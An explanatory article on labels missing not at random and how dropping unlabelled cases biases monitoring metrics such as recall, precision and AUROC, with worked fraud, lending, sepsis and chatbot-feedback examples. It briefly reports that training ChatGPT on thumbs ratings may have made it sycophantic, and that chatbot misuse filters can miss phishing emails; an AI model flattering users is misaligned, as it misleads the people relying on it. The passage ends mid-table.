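# Labels missing not at random, and why dropping unlabelled cases can mislead the monitoring of AI models

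## What is a missing label, and what do the three categories of missingness mean?

In machine learning, a label, also called ground truth, is the true outcome of a case on which a model has made a prediction, such as whether a card payment was fraudulent, whether a patient had the disease, or whether a chatbot's answer was correct. A label is missing when the people who score the model do not know how the case turned out. Labels are missing not at random when the chance of learning an outcome depends on the outcome itself, even among cases that look identical on record. This matters because whoever runs a deployed model usually scores it only on the cases with known outcomes. If the frauds a model missed are discovered less often than the frauds it caught, the score is wrong, and collecting more cases in the same way does not correct it.

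### Monitoring and the need for labels

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" for any measurement of an AI system that is at least partly in operation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose as determining whether the system still operates as expected. Monitoring ordinary software mostly means watching response times, error rates and availability. A model can do well on all of these while its predictions get worse. For example, a fraud model trained on last year's scams can miss new kinds of scam while still returning a valid number within milliseconds.

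Without labels, a bank can still see that its model flagged 17% of payments last month and 22% this month. The increase may mean that fraud has risen and the model is catching it, or that the model has started flagging honest customers, and the bank would need to respond in opposite ways. Naveed and colleagues make the same point more generally, that shifts in a model's outputs do not by themselves establish that performance has fallen. An earlier review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), treats accuracy and precision as impossible to measure without labelled data.

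Labels are often scarce. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 15 report problems with ground truth that arrives late, never arrives, or is lost because someone acted on the prediction. Rao and colleagues list the lack of good ground truth among the barriers to monitoring, and add that without good ground truth, evaluators often cannot reliably tell whether a language model's output is correct.

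Some operators use a stand-in for the missing label. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a medical imaging scheme in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and hospitals compare these "surrogate labels" with the imaging model's predictions. Surrogate labels are guesses with errors of their own, so the actual labels are still missing.

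### A worked example and its metrics

Suppose a bank runs a fraud model over 10,000 card transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Assume for now that someone knows which ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

Four common metrics come straight from this table:

- Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags: 800 / 1,000 = 0.80.
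- Specificity is the share of legitimate payments that it leaves alone: 8,100 / 9,000 = 0.90.
- Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent: 800 / 1,700 = 0.47.
- Accuracy is the share of all payments that it gets right: (800 + 8,100) / 10,000 = 0.89.

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. A model that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.90 here, slightly higher than the real model's. To compute precision, the bank needs labels only for the 1,700 flagged payments. To compute recall, it also needs to know how many of the 8,300 payments the model let through were fraudulent, and nobody had a reason to check those.

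Two further metrics use the model's score, the number between 0 and 1 that it assigns to each payment before a threshold turns the number into a flag. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment, with ties counting half. The table only narrows this model's AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.98. A flagged fraud always scores higher than an unflagged legitimate payment, which covers 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of all pairs of a fraud and a legitimate payment. An unflagged fraud always scores lower than a flagged legitimate payment, which covers another 2%. In the remaining 26% of pairs, both payments fall on the same side of the threshold, so either could have the higher score.

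A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, explain this with weather forecasts. If a model gives a 20% chance of rain on 1,000 occasions, it should rain on roughly 200 of them. Likewise, of 1,000 payments that a calibrated fraud model scores at 0.20, about 200 turn out to be fraud. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a calibrated model leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes every probability half what it should be.

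### Three ways for a label to be missing

In practice the bank knows whether a payment was fraudulent for only some of the 10,000 payments. Let Y be the label, 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. Let X be the payment's record, which consists of its amount, merchant and time, and the model's score and flag. The labelling indicator R equals 1 if the bank has the label and 0 otherwise. The labelling mechanism is the process that determines which payments get a label. It is written P(R = 1 | X, Y), the chance that a payment with record X and true outcome Y gets a label.

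In this set-up, X is complete for every payment and only Y can be missing. Survey researchers call this pattern "univariate nonresponse" (*A Novel Test of Missing Completely at Random*, 2023). It is the simplest pattern of missing data, which keeps the definitions short.

Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of getting one is the same whatever the record and whatever the truth:

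P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1).

If a bank draws 2,000 of the 10,000 payments by lottery and investigates each one, its labels are missing completely at random (MCAR), because every payment had the same 0.20 chance of being labelled.

Labels are missing at random (MAR) if the chance may depend on the record but, given the record, does not depend on the truth:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X).

Suppose the bank's analysts check all 1,700 flagged payments and a random tenth of the others. They can expect labels for 820 of the 1,000 frauds (82%) and for 1,710 of the 9,000 legitimate payments (19%). This gap arises only because frauds are flagged more often. A flagged payment always gets a label, and an unflagged one has a one-in-ten chance whether it is fraudulent or not. The standard name for this pattern is "missing at random", which is unfortunate because the labels are spread so unevenly.

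Labels are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of getting a label still depends on Y after X is taken into account, so that P(R = 1 | X, Y) differs between Y = 1 and Y = 0 for at least some kinds of payment. Suppose the analysts again check every payment the model flags but leave the unflagged ones to the customers. Cardholders call the bank when they find a charge they did not make, and their calls identify 120 of the 200 missed frauds. Hardly anyone calls about a purchase they did make, so the bank gets confirmation for only 405 of the 8,100 legitimate payments. If those rates hold among payments with the same recorded features, a fraud is twelve times as likely as a legitimate payment to get a label.

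The chance of getting a label under each of the three processes is:

| | Flagged, fraudulent | Flagged, legitimate | Unflagged, fraudulent | Unflagged, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR: lottery | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MAR: all flagged, a tenth of the rest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MNAR: all flagged, customers report the rest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

### The category depends on the record

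The same reviews can leave labels MAR or MNAR, depending on what the bank records. For example, an analyst might browse the 8,300 unflagged payments and open half of those where the delivery address differs from the billing address, and 5% of the rest. Of the 400 payments with mismatched addresses, 100 are frauds. The other 7,900 payments contain the remaining 100 missed frauds.

If the log shows for every payment whether the addresses matched, the labels are MAR. A mismatched payment had a 50% chance of being labelled and any other payment had a 5% chance, whether or not it was fraudulent. If that column is deleted, the labels become MNAR, even though the analyst has done nothing differently. The bank still holds labels for 55 of the 200 missed frauds (27.5%) and 540 of the 8,100 legitimate payments (6.7%), but nothing left in the log explains the difference.

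An unlogged reason can be harmless. If the analyst had picked payments by the last digit of the card number, losing the digits would not matter, because they have nothing to do with fraud. Logging the reason does not always help, because many review tools ask for one only when somebody opens a case. A note reading "opened because of address mismatch" then exists only for labelled payments, so the bank cannot compare them with unlabelled payments of the same kind. The bank needs a record of the fact behind the reason, such as whether the addresses matched, for the payments the analyst passed over too.

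*Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data* (Bojinov, Pillai and Rubin, 2018) credits *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions* (Mealli and Rubin, 2015) with formalising the intuition that having a larger number of fully observed covariates (variables on file for every case) makes the MAR assumption more plausible. The analyst's note is not on file for every case, so it does not meet this condition.

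### Where the terms come from, and a trap in their use

The vocabulary goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin. In *Missing at Random*, a bulletin of the Educational Testing Service, Rubin (1973) noted that most articles on missing values assumed the data were "missing at random" and ignored why values were missing. He set out to define the phrase precisely. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) then gave the weakest general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the missingness and still draw correct inferences.

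In that work, to "ignore" missingness means only to estimate the parameters of a statistical model without also modelling how the data went missing. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, worry that practitioners take it as permission to forget that some data are missing. A bank cannot decide from MAR alone whether it may drop the unlabelled payments before computing recall.

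According to Seaman and colleagues, Rubin's 1976 paper used a companion condition to "missing at random", called "observed at random", and did not mention MCAR. The two conditions together amount to what people now call MCAR. Textbooks tend to credit all three categories to the 1976 paper, as the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* does, but this is slightly inaccurate.

Rubin's original definition also concerned the particular gaps in a particular dataset, whereas most later authors mean a property of the process that makes the gaps. Seaman and colleagues describe an exchange of letters in which this difference led two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, to opposite conclusions about one example. In the example, a variable's chance of going missing depended on its own value, but every value was observed. Heitjan called the data missing at random because nothing was missing,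 while Diggle disagreed because the process was still selective. Diggle's sense is the useful one for monitoring, which repeats every month, because a process that happens to deliver every label one month may still lose labels selectively the next. The formulas above use his sense. Mealli and Rubin caution that MAR is not in general a statement about conditional independence, but it reduces to one when the cases are independent and only the label can be missing.

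"MCAR" means different things in different fields. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) defines it as f(r | x, y) = f(r | x), so missingness (r) may depend on covariates (x) but not on outcomes (y). If the model's flag counts as a covariate, the bank that checks all flagged payments and a tenth of the rest has MCAR labels under this definition. Dervovic and Cashmore, writing about evaluating machine-learning models, reserve MCAR for missingness unrelated to any of the data, which makes the same bank's labels MAR. Seaman and colleagues report a third name for missingness that depends only on covariates, "covariate-dependent MCAR".

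The definitions differ because Molenberghs and colleagues have in mind studies that measure each person several times, where it is useful to have a separate term for people who drop out because of an earlier reading that the researchers saw. A payment has one label and no earlier readings, so in their scheme MAR and MCAR become the same thing. Someone who reads that dropping incomplete cases is harmless under MCAR, and has the wider definition in mind, may apply that advice to the bank's review policy, where it does not hold for recall.

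M = 1 means a missing label in Dervovic and Cashmore but an observed value in Seaman and colleagues, so the notation is easy to misread.

### MAR as a statement about the labels

The definitions so far describe the chance of getting a label. MAR has a second form, which describes the labels themselves:

P(Y | X, R = 0) = P(Y | X, R = 1).

Among payments with the same record, fraud is equally common in the unlabelled group and the labelled one. Slides from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) describe this as two units with the same observed values having the same statistical behaviour on everything else, whether or not it was observed.

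The two forms are equivalent by Bayes' theorem, which gives, for r = 0 or 1,

P(Y | X, R = r) = P(Y | X) × P(R = r | X, Y) / P(R = r | X).

If labelling does not depend on Y given X, the fraction equals 1 for both values of r, so both groups have the fraud rate P(Y | X). Conversely, if the two groups have the same fraud rate, it must be the overall rate P(Y | X), so the fraction is 1 and labelling does not depend on Y given X. Molenberghs and colleagues prove a general version and write out the case that matches the bank's, where one variable is always observed and another is sometimes missing.

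When analysts check a random tenth of the unflagged payments, 20 of the 830 labelled payments are fraudulent, as are 180 of the 7,470 unlabelled ones, a rate of 2.4% in each group. When the labels come from customer reports instead, 120 of the 525 labelled payments are fraudulent (23%), compared with 80 of the 7,775 unlabelled ones (1%).

The equation needs some payments on each side. If the bank labels every payment of a kind, as it does with flagged payments, the left side is empty and no labels are missing. If it labels none, the right side is empty and the bank has no labelled payments from which to estimate the fraud rate. Statisticians call the requirement that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled "overlap".

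Even with overlap, the left side describes payments whose labels are missing. We know that 80 of the 7,775 unlabelled payments were frauds only because the example started from a complete table. A real bank would see 120 frauds among its 525 labelled payments and, if it assumed the labels were MAR, would expect about 1,780 more among the unlabelled ones.

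## Why do labels go missing in deployed systems?

The bank in the example was missing labels because its analysts skipped most unflagged payments and cardholders rarely confirm purchases they did make. Other systems are missing labels for other reasons, and the reason largely determines whether the labels are MAR or MNAR. The table lists six common causes.

| Cause | Who or what decides that a label appears | Usual category | What the record must hold for MAR |
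|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time, and how quickly each outcome shows | MNAR while cases are recent | The date of each case, with early labels set aside |
| Review of flagged cases only | The model's flag | MAR, but without overlap | The flag, which is already on file |
| Refused loans, detained defendants | The lender or judge | MNAR if a person decides; MAR without overlap if software does | Everything the decision-maker knew, for refused cases too |
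| Tests not ordered | The clinician | MNAR | The signs that prompt a test, for untested patients too |
| Action on the model's warning | The staff who respond | MNAR | Whether staff acted, and what they knew when they chose |
| Voluntary feedback | The user | MNAR | The user's opinion of the answer, which silent users do not leave |

### Delay

A cardholder typically has one to three months to dispute a payment. If the bank evaluates its model after two weeks, it has labels for the frauds that cardholders noticed quickly and for almost no legitimate payments. Loans have the same problem over a period of years. A borrower with a three-year loan can default in month four, but the lender cannot confirm full repayment until much later. After one year, most of the final labels on that year's loans are defaults.

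These labels are MNAR because bad outcomes show earlier than good ones. The lender can make them MAR by recording the date of each loan and ignoring its label, even a known default, until its full term has passed. Whether a loan has a label then depends only on its age. But then no recent loan has a label, so the lender has to assume that recent loans behave like old ones, which is what monitoring was supposed to check.

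A bank can also label every undisputed payment as legitimate once the dispute period ends. Every payment then has a label, but any fraud that the cardholder never noticed is wrongly labelled as legitimate.

### Review of flagged cases only

Suppose the bank's analysts check every flagged payment and no others, and the bank has no other source of labels. Whether a payment is labelled then depends only on the flag, which the bank records, so the labels are missing at random (MAR) by definition. But the bank still cannot estimate recall, because unflagged payments have no chance of being labelled (a lack of overlap). It would have to check some of them as well.

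Labels for unflagged cases often come from people who notice a problem, so they are missing not at random (MNAR). Whether a case gets a label depends heavily on who is in a position to notice it. A missed card fraud has a victim who reads the statement and calls the bank. On a social network, users report posts they find harmful, but a threatening post in a group whose members approve of it may get no reports. The network could explain part of this difference by recording which group a post appeared in and how many people saw it.

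Missing labels are a harder problem for filters that screen an AI service for misuse. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a phishing email has no reason to report it, and the victim never sees the conversation. The operator may learn of a few cases through a police inquiry, but those are unlikely to be typical of what the filter missed.

### Refused loans and detained defendants

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for labels that appear only when an earlier decision went one way. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as its main example and stresses that judges act on information that is not in the data.

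Sometimes software makes the decision alone. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a lender whose model scores each applicant from recorded features. The lender accepts everyone above a threshold and sees repayment only for them. These labels are missing at random (MAR), because whether a label is missing depends only on the recorded score, but there is no overlap below the threshold, since no applicant there has a label.

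In a small example from Valdrighi and colleagues, every applicant would repay, but the model refuses nine in ten of them because of a single feature. If the lender retrains only on the accepted tenth, who all repay, the new model relies on that feature as heavily as its settings allow. If the lender had labels for everyone, retraining would give the feature no weight.

When a person makes the decision that determines whether a label is observed, the labels are probably missing not at random (MNAR). A judge deciding whether to release a defendant may notice that the defendant's family has come to court, which may predict whether the defendant will return but is not in the data. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that the decision is independent of the label given the recorded features, which amounts to missing at random (MAR). This assumption is reasonable for software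 that uses only the recorded features, but doubtful for a judge. For it to hold for a judge, the court would have to record everything the judge considered, for both detained and released defendants.

Labels can still be missing not at random after a model is added if a person makes the final decision. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions. These tools inform judges, who can still act on what they see in court.

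### Hidden outcomes and outcomes that never came about

An unflagged payment is either fraudulent or legitimate even if nobody checks it, and a phone call to the cardholder may still reveal the hidden label. A refused applicant never had a loan to repay, so no repayment record exists. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* distinguishes hidden labels from nonexistent ones in a footnote and covers both with the same framework.

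For the refused applicant, the lender wants to know a counterfactual, which is an outcome that would have occurred under a different decision. Let Y(1) be what an applicant would do if the lender granted the loan. MAR then becomes

P(Y(1) | X, refused) = P(Y(1) | X, granted).

In words, among applicants with the same record, those whom the lender refused would have repaid as often as those whom it accepted.

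The formula has the same form as before, but the lender can't test it by going back to old cases. A bank that doubts its labels can investigate last month's unflagged payments, whereas a lender has to grant some loans that it would normally refuse and bear the losses. Even then, it learns only about new applicants and can't recover the outcomes of past refusals.

A counterfactual also needs a more careful definition than a hidden label does. An applicant who would repay $5,000 at 6% interest might default on $20,000 at 15%, so whether she would have repaid has no answer until the lender specifies the loan. Similarly, Liu and colleagues list a judge's bail options as release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. A defendant might miss a court date if released without conditions but attend if supervised.

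Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have a record of whether they repaid. This record is useful evidence about the applicant, but the other loan may have had different terms, so the record is a stand-in for the label the lender wants.

Filling the empty field with what literally happened is a more serious mistake. A detained defendant does not skip bail. If the court's database records this as "did not fail to appear", every high-risk defendant whom a judge detained will look like a false alarm.

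### Tests a clinician did not order

Whether a patient has a disease can stay unknown until someone orders the right test. Hospitals usually have routine measurements for every patient, but a definitive diagnosis only for those a clinician chose to test. Clinicians base this choice partly on things that aren't recorded, such as how ill the patient looks. Among patients with identical records, those tested are therefore more likely to have the disease, so the labels are missing not at random (MNAR). Statisticians call the resulting error in a test's measured accuracy "verification bias".

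Untested patients can also get a label later, if they come back. Someone whose disease was missed may get worse and return, while someone who was healthy does not, so here too whether the label is missing depends on the true outcome.

The labels would be MAR if the hospital followed a fixed rule based on recorded values, such as testing everyone above a set score and a random share of the rest. Without such a rule, they would be MAR only if clinicians recorded the signs that influence them for every patient, including those they don't test.

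The number of hidden cases can be large. Liu and colleagues cite an outside validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The model produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. A hospital that looked for sepsis only after an alert would have counted none of the missed patients.

### Action taken because of the warning

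A model's warning can change the outcome it predicted. As Valdrighi and colleagues point out, predicting that a patient has a high risk of a disease can prompt early treatment that helps the patient avoid it. Liu and colleagues report that some early-warning systems for sepsis in hospitals led to more treatment, and that mortality was lower after another such system was introduced than before. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it is consistent with warnings preventing some deaths.

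Suppose a model warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. The hospital then records 20 cases of sepsis among the 100 warnings, which gives a precision of 0.20. The model's precision as a forecast of what would happen without treatment was 0.60. More effective treatment would have lowered the measured precision further.

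This problem is easy to overlook because no field in the database is empty. The hospital has an outcome for every patient, but for treated patients it is the outcome with treatment. Their outcome without treatment is a counterfactual, like a refused applicant's repayment.

If staff treat every flagged patient and nobody else, the untreated outcomes are missing at random (MAR), but there is no overlap because no flagged patient goes untreated. If staff treat only the flagged patients who look sickest, the outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR). The hospital would need to record who received treatment, when, and what staff knew when they chose. It could then mark what would have happened to treated patients without treatment as missing, instead of entering "no sepsis".

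The label can sometimes still be collected after someone acts on a warning. Blocking a suspicious payment doesn't change whether the cardholder made it, so the bank can still ask them.

### Voluntary feedback on chatbot answers

Most chatbots let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer, but few users do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied the logs of a coding assistant at Google from March to May 2025. The 372 developers in their sample rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and these ratings covered 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

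Other products have similar rates. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* that fewer than 2% of the reports the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant produced between February and August 2025 had ratings. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users voted on 690 of 27,587 AI-written review comments, or 2.5%.

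People do give feedback when asked. Participants in a trial deployment described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) were told to submit feedback, and they sent 96 submissions for 111 conversations.

A low rate of rating matters because users choose which answers to rate. If chance alone decided, a service with a million answers a day could still learn a great deal from the 1% that were rated. Users also seem to choose differently when they rate an answer than when they react to it in a typed message. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Typed feedback tends to be negative. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of developers' messages and classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive.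 *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation without comment.

These are different products with different users, so the gap may partly reflect the quality of the answers. Still, an operator who counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could easily reach the opposite conclusion from one who read messages. Sharma and colleagues warn that users may be more likely to rate notably helpful or notably problematic interactions, and that their percentages do not apply to Claude's general traffic.

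The 2025 and 2026 figures include little information about who gives ratings. The closest evidence is a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, reported in Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024). Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, but the association was weak and the sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general. Among the 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, the most common reason was that they did not know they could.

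Serious failures may be especially likely to go unrated. In the user tests in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for unhelpful answers, but when the scenario involved something potentially harmful, some looked for another way to report it. If a product has a separate form for such reports, its operator has to combine the two sources, or the worst answers will be missing from the ratings.

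A user's rating is also a poor substitute for a correctness label. Nam and colleagues note that users can be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher approval to interactions with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal for its April 2025 update of ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users.

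Operators can record how often someone uses the product, what the question was about and which feedback channels were available, and each would explain some of the missing ratings. However, whether users click to rate an answer depends largely on what they think of it. Operators have no record of that opinion for users who don't respond, so the ratings are likely to remain missing not at random (MNAR).

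### How monitoring tools deal with missing labels

Naveed and colleagues treat all of this as one challenge, "ground truth unavailability". In their November 2026 review, 15 sources report the challenge, but only eight offer some way of addressing it. Those eight mostly replace the label with a proxy, such as user behaviour. Naveed and colleagues say two problems remain open: how far to trust a proxy compared with the actual label, and how to account for the changes that retraining and other interventions cause.

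There is also little evidence about how well monitors work in general. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Most of the unevaluated claims come from the websites of monitoring tools. The dataset-based evaluations mainly test whether a monitor detects failures that someone has already found, and such tests cannot measure how it performs on failures that never received a label.

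## When does dropping unlabelled cases bias a metric?

The simplest way to handle unlabelled cases is to drop them and compute the metric on the rest, which statisticians call listwise deletion or complete-case analysis. Whether the result is correct depends on the metric and on why labels are missing. From the same set of labels, the bank can compute the correct precision for its fraud model but a specificity about half the true value.

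### The exact error in accuracy

Let C equal 1 if the model was right about a case and 0 if it was wrong. The true accuracy is E[C], the average of C over all cases. The bank can only average C over cases with a label (R = 1), which gives

E[C | R = 1] = E[CR] / P(R = 1).

The error is this value minus the true accuracy:

E[CR] / P(R = 1) − E[C] = (E[CR] − E[C] × P(R = 1)) / P(R = 1) = Cov(C, R) / P(R = 1).

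The covariance Cov(C, R) is positive if the bank is more likely to have a label when the model was right, negative if it is more likely to have one when the model was wrong, and zero if a label is equally likely in both cases. Nothing else about the labelling mechanism affects accuracy.

Suppose again that analysts check all 1,700 flagged payments and a random tenth of the other 8,300. The bank then has 2,530 labels, so P(R = 1) = 0.253. The model was right about 1,610 of these payments, so E[CR] = 0.161. The covariance is 0.161 − 0.89 × 0.253 = −0.064, and dividing by 0.253 gives an error of −0.254. The bank therefore measures an accuracy of 0.636 instead of the true 0.89. Analysts check every alarm, and 900 of the model's 1,100 mistakes are false alarms, so the bank has labels for 84% of the wrong predictions but only 18% of the right ones.

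Odds give the same result with less arithmetic. The model is right 8,900 times and wrong 1,100 times, so its odds of being right are about 8.1 to 1. Dropping unlabelled cases multiplies these odds by the labelling rate for correct cases divided by the rate for incorrect ones, 0.18 / 0.84. The new odds are about 1.73 to 1, which is an accuracy of 0.634.

### Why more labels do not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the covariance formula for the average of any quantity in any sample, random or not. He then rewrites it as a product of three factors:

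error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between C and R, f is the share of cases that have a label, and σ is the standard deviation of C. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is exact however the labels arose, provided the recorded labels are correct. For the bank it gives −0.47 × 1.72 × 0.31, the same error of about −0.25.

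The number of labels affects the bias only through f, the share of cases they cover. If the bank processes ten times as many payments under the same review policy, it gets 25,300 labels and still measures 0.636. The usual 95% confidence interval narrows from 0.618–0.655 to 0.630–0.642, which makes the estimate look more trustworthy, but both intervals are far from 0.89. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

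Random sampling avoids the problem because it keeps ρ small, typically around 1/√N for a population of N cases. When labelling depends on a flag or a customer's choice, ρ need not shrink as N grows. If ρ and f stay fixed, the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, grows with √N. With ten times the traffic, the bank's estimate is about 3.2 times as many standard errors from the truth.

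Meng also shows that an equally good estimate would need only about f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) randomly chosen cases. For the bank's 2,530 labels this gives 1.5, so the bank would learn about as much about its model's accuracy by checking one or two payments picked at random. That correlation is large, but small ones are damaging too. At ρ = 0.05, data on half of a population give an estimate no better than 400 random cases would, even when that half is about 115 million people, as it was for eligible US voters in 2016.

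Whether users rate a chatbot's answer may well correlate slightly with whether the answer is correct. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers, of which 89% are correct, and users rate 1% of them. Suppose also, generously, that every rating is a reliable label. If users rate 1.14% of the wrong answers and 0.98% of the correct ones, the correlation ρ between being rated and being correct is only about −0.005. The million ratings then give an accuracy of 0.874 instead of 0.89, with a margin of error below 0.001. They estimate accuracy about as well as 400 answers chosen at random would. Meng estimated a correlation of this size in a large 2016 election survey, for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump.

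Labelling nearly every case limits the bias. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes that a 99% sample gives almost no error even if the sampling was somewhat biased, but that with less coverage, even a small bias is very difficult to overcome. For accuracy, the error from dropping unlabelled cases can never exceed the unlabelled share, so at 99% coverage it is at most one percentage point.

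When fraud is rare, recall can be much more biased than accuracy, even if nearly all payments have labels. If the bank had labels for all but 100 of its 10,000 payments, and those 100 were all frauds the model missed, it would measure an accuracy of 0.899 instead of 0.89, but a recall of 0.889 instead of 0.80. To trust its measured recall, the bank needs labels for nearly all frauds, which it may lack even with labels for 99% of payments.

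### Four ways of labelling the same payments

The four cases below start from the same 10,000 payments and differ only in which of them get a label:

- **Case A (MCAR):** the bank labels a random half of all payments.
- **Case B (MAR):** it labels all flagged payments and a random tenth of the others.
- **Case C (MNAR):** it labels a random half of the frauds and every legitimate payment.
- **Case D (MNAR):** it labels all flagged payments, half of the missed frauds, and a tenth of the unflagged legitimate payments.

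To work out AUROC and calibration too, suppose the model gives every flagged payment a score of 0.47 and every other payment a score of 0.024. These scores match the actual fraud rates in the two groups, so the model is calibrated. With only two scores, AUROC is the average of recall and specificity.

| | All payments | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged frauds | 800 | 400 | 800 | 400 | 800 |
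| Missed frauds | 200 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged legitimate | 900 | 450 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Unflagged legitimate | 8,100 | 4,050 | 810 | 8,100 | 810 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.976 | 0.80 | 0.889 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.474 | 0.90 | 0.474 |
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.636 | 0.895 | 0.617 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.85 | 0.681 |
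| Fraud rate among unflagged | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 11.0% |

In case A, measured recall differs from the true value only by chance. A random half contains about 500 frauds, so the difference would usually be no more than 0.025.

Case B is a common way to run a fraud team, and it makes the model look almost perfect at catching fraud. The bank sees 800 caught frauds and only 20 missed ones, because analysts never look at the other 180. Specificity looks too low, because the bank has labels for every false alarm but for only a tenth of the payments that the model correctly left alone. Precision is correct, because every flagged payment has a label.

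Verification bias in medical tests follows the same pattern. When people who test positive are more likely to have their disease status checked, excluding the unchecked people overestimates sensitivity (the medical name for recall) and underestimates specificity, according to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* cites a review that found it in 15 of 42 paediatric studies from 1987 to 1989.

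Case C could arise if the bank confirms legitimate payments automatically while its investigators finish only half of their fraud cases, in no particular order. Dropping the unlabelled cases then removes the same proportion of caught and missed frauds, so recall is still right. Specificity is right too, because every legitimate payment has a label. But the flagged payments with labels now include 400 frauds instead of 800, alongside the same 900 false alarms, so precision falls to 0.31. The model also looks badly calibrated, because only 31% of the labelled payments that it scores at 0.47 are frauds.

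*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) gives the general formula for this effect. When only the mix of positive and negative cases changes, the odds of a positive are multiplied by the same constant for every kind of case. In case C that constant is one half. The ranking of payments by likelihood of fraud stays the same, but every probability changes.

Case D resembles the earlier example of customer reports. Its labels are MNAR and those in case B are MAR, yet its recall of 0.889 is closer to the truth than case B's 0.976, because the customers' reports add 80 more missed frauds to the labelled cases. But the reports also make the unflagged payments appear to contain 11% fraud instead of 2.4%, so the model seems to underestimate risk. In case B the bank can correct its figures by reweighting, because it knows that it checked one unflagged payment in ten. It would need further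 information to correct them in case D.

### A rule for each metric

The covariance formula explains all of these results, because recall, specificity and precision are each a share of some group. Recall, for example, is the share of frauds that the model flags. If we apply the formula to frauds alone, the error in recall is the covariance between being flagged and having a label, divided by the share of frauds with a label. Recall is therefore correct if flagged and missed frauds are equally likely to get a label.

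The odds version gives the size of the error. The true odds that the model flags a fraud are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. In case B the bank labels flagged frauds at ten times the rate of missed ones, so the odds among labelled frauds are 40 to 1 and measured recall is 40/41 = 0.976. In case D it labels flagged frauds at twice the rate of missed ones, so the odds are 8 to 1 and measured recall is 8/9 = 0.889.

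The table applies the same reasoning to each metric.

| Metric | Correct if these are equally likely to get a label | Labelling depends on the label alone | Labelling depends on recorded features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Flagged and missed frauds | Unchanged | Can change |
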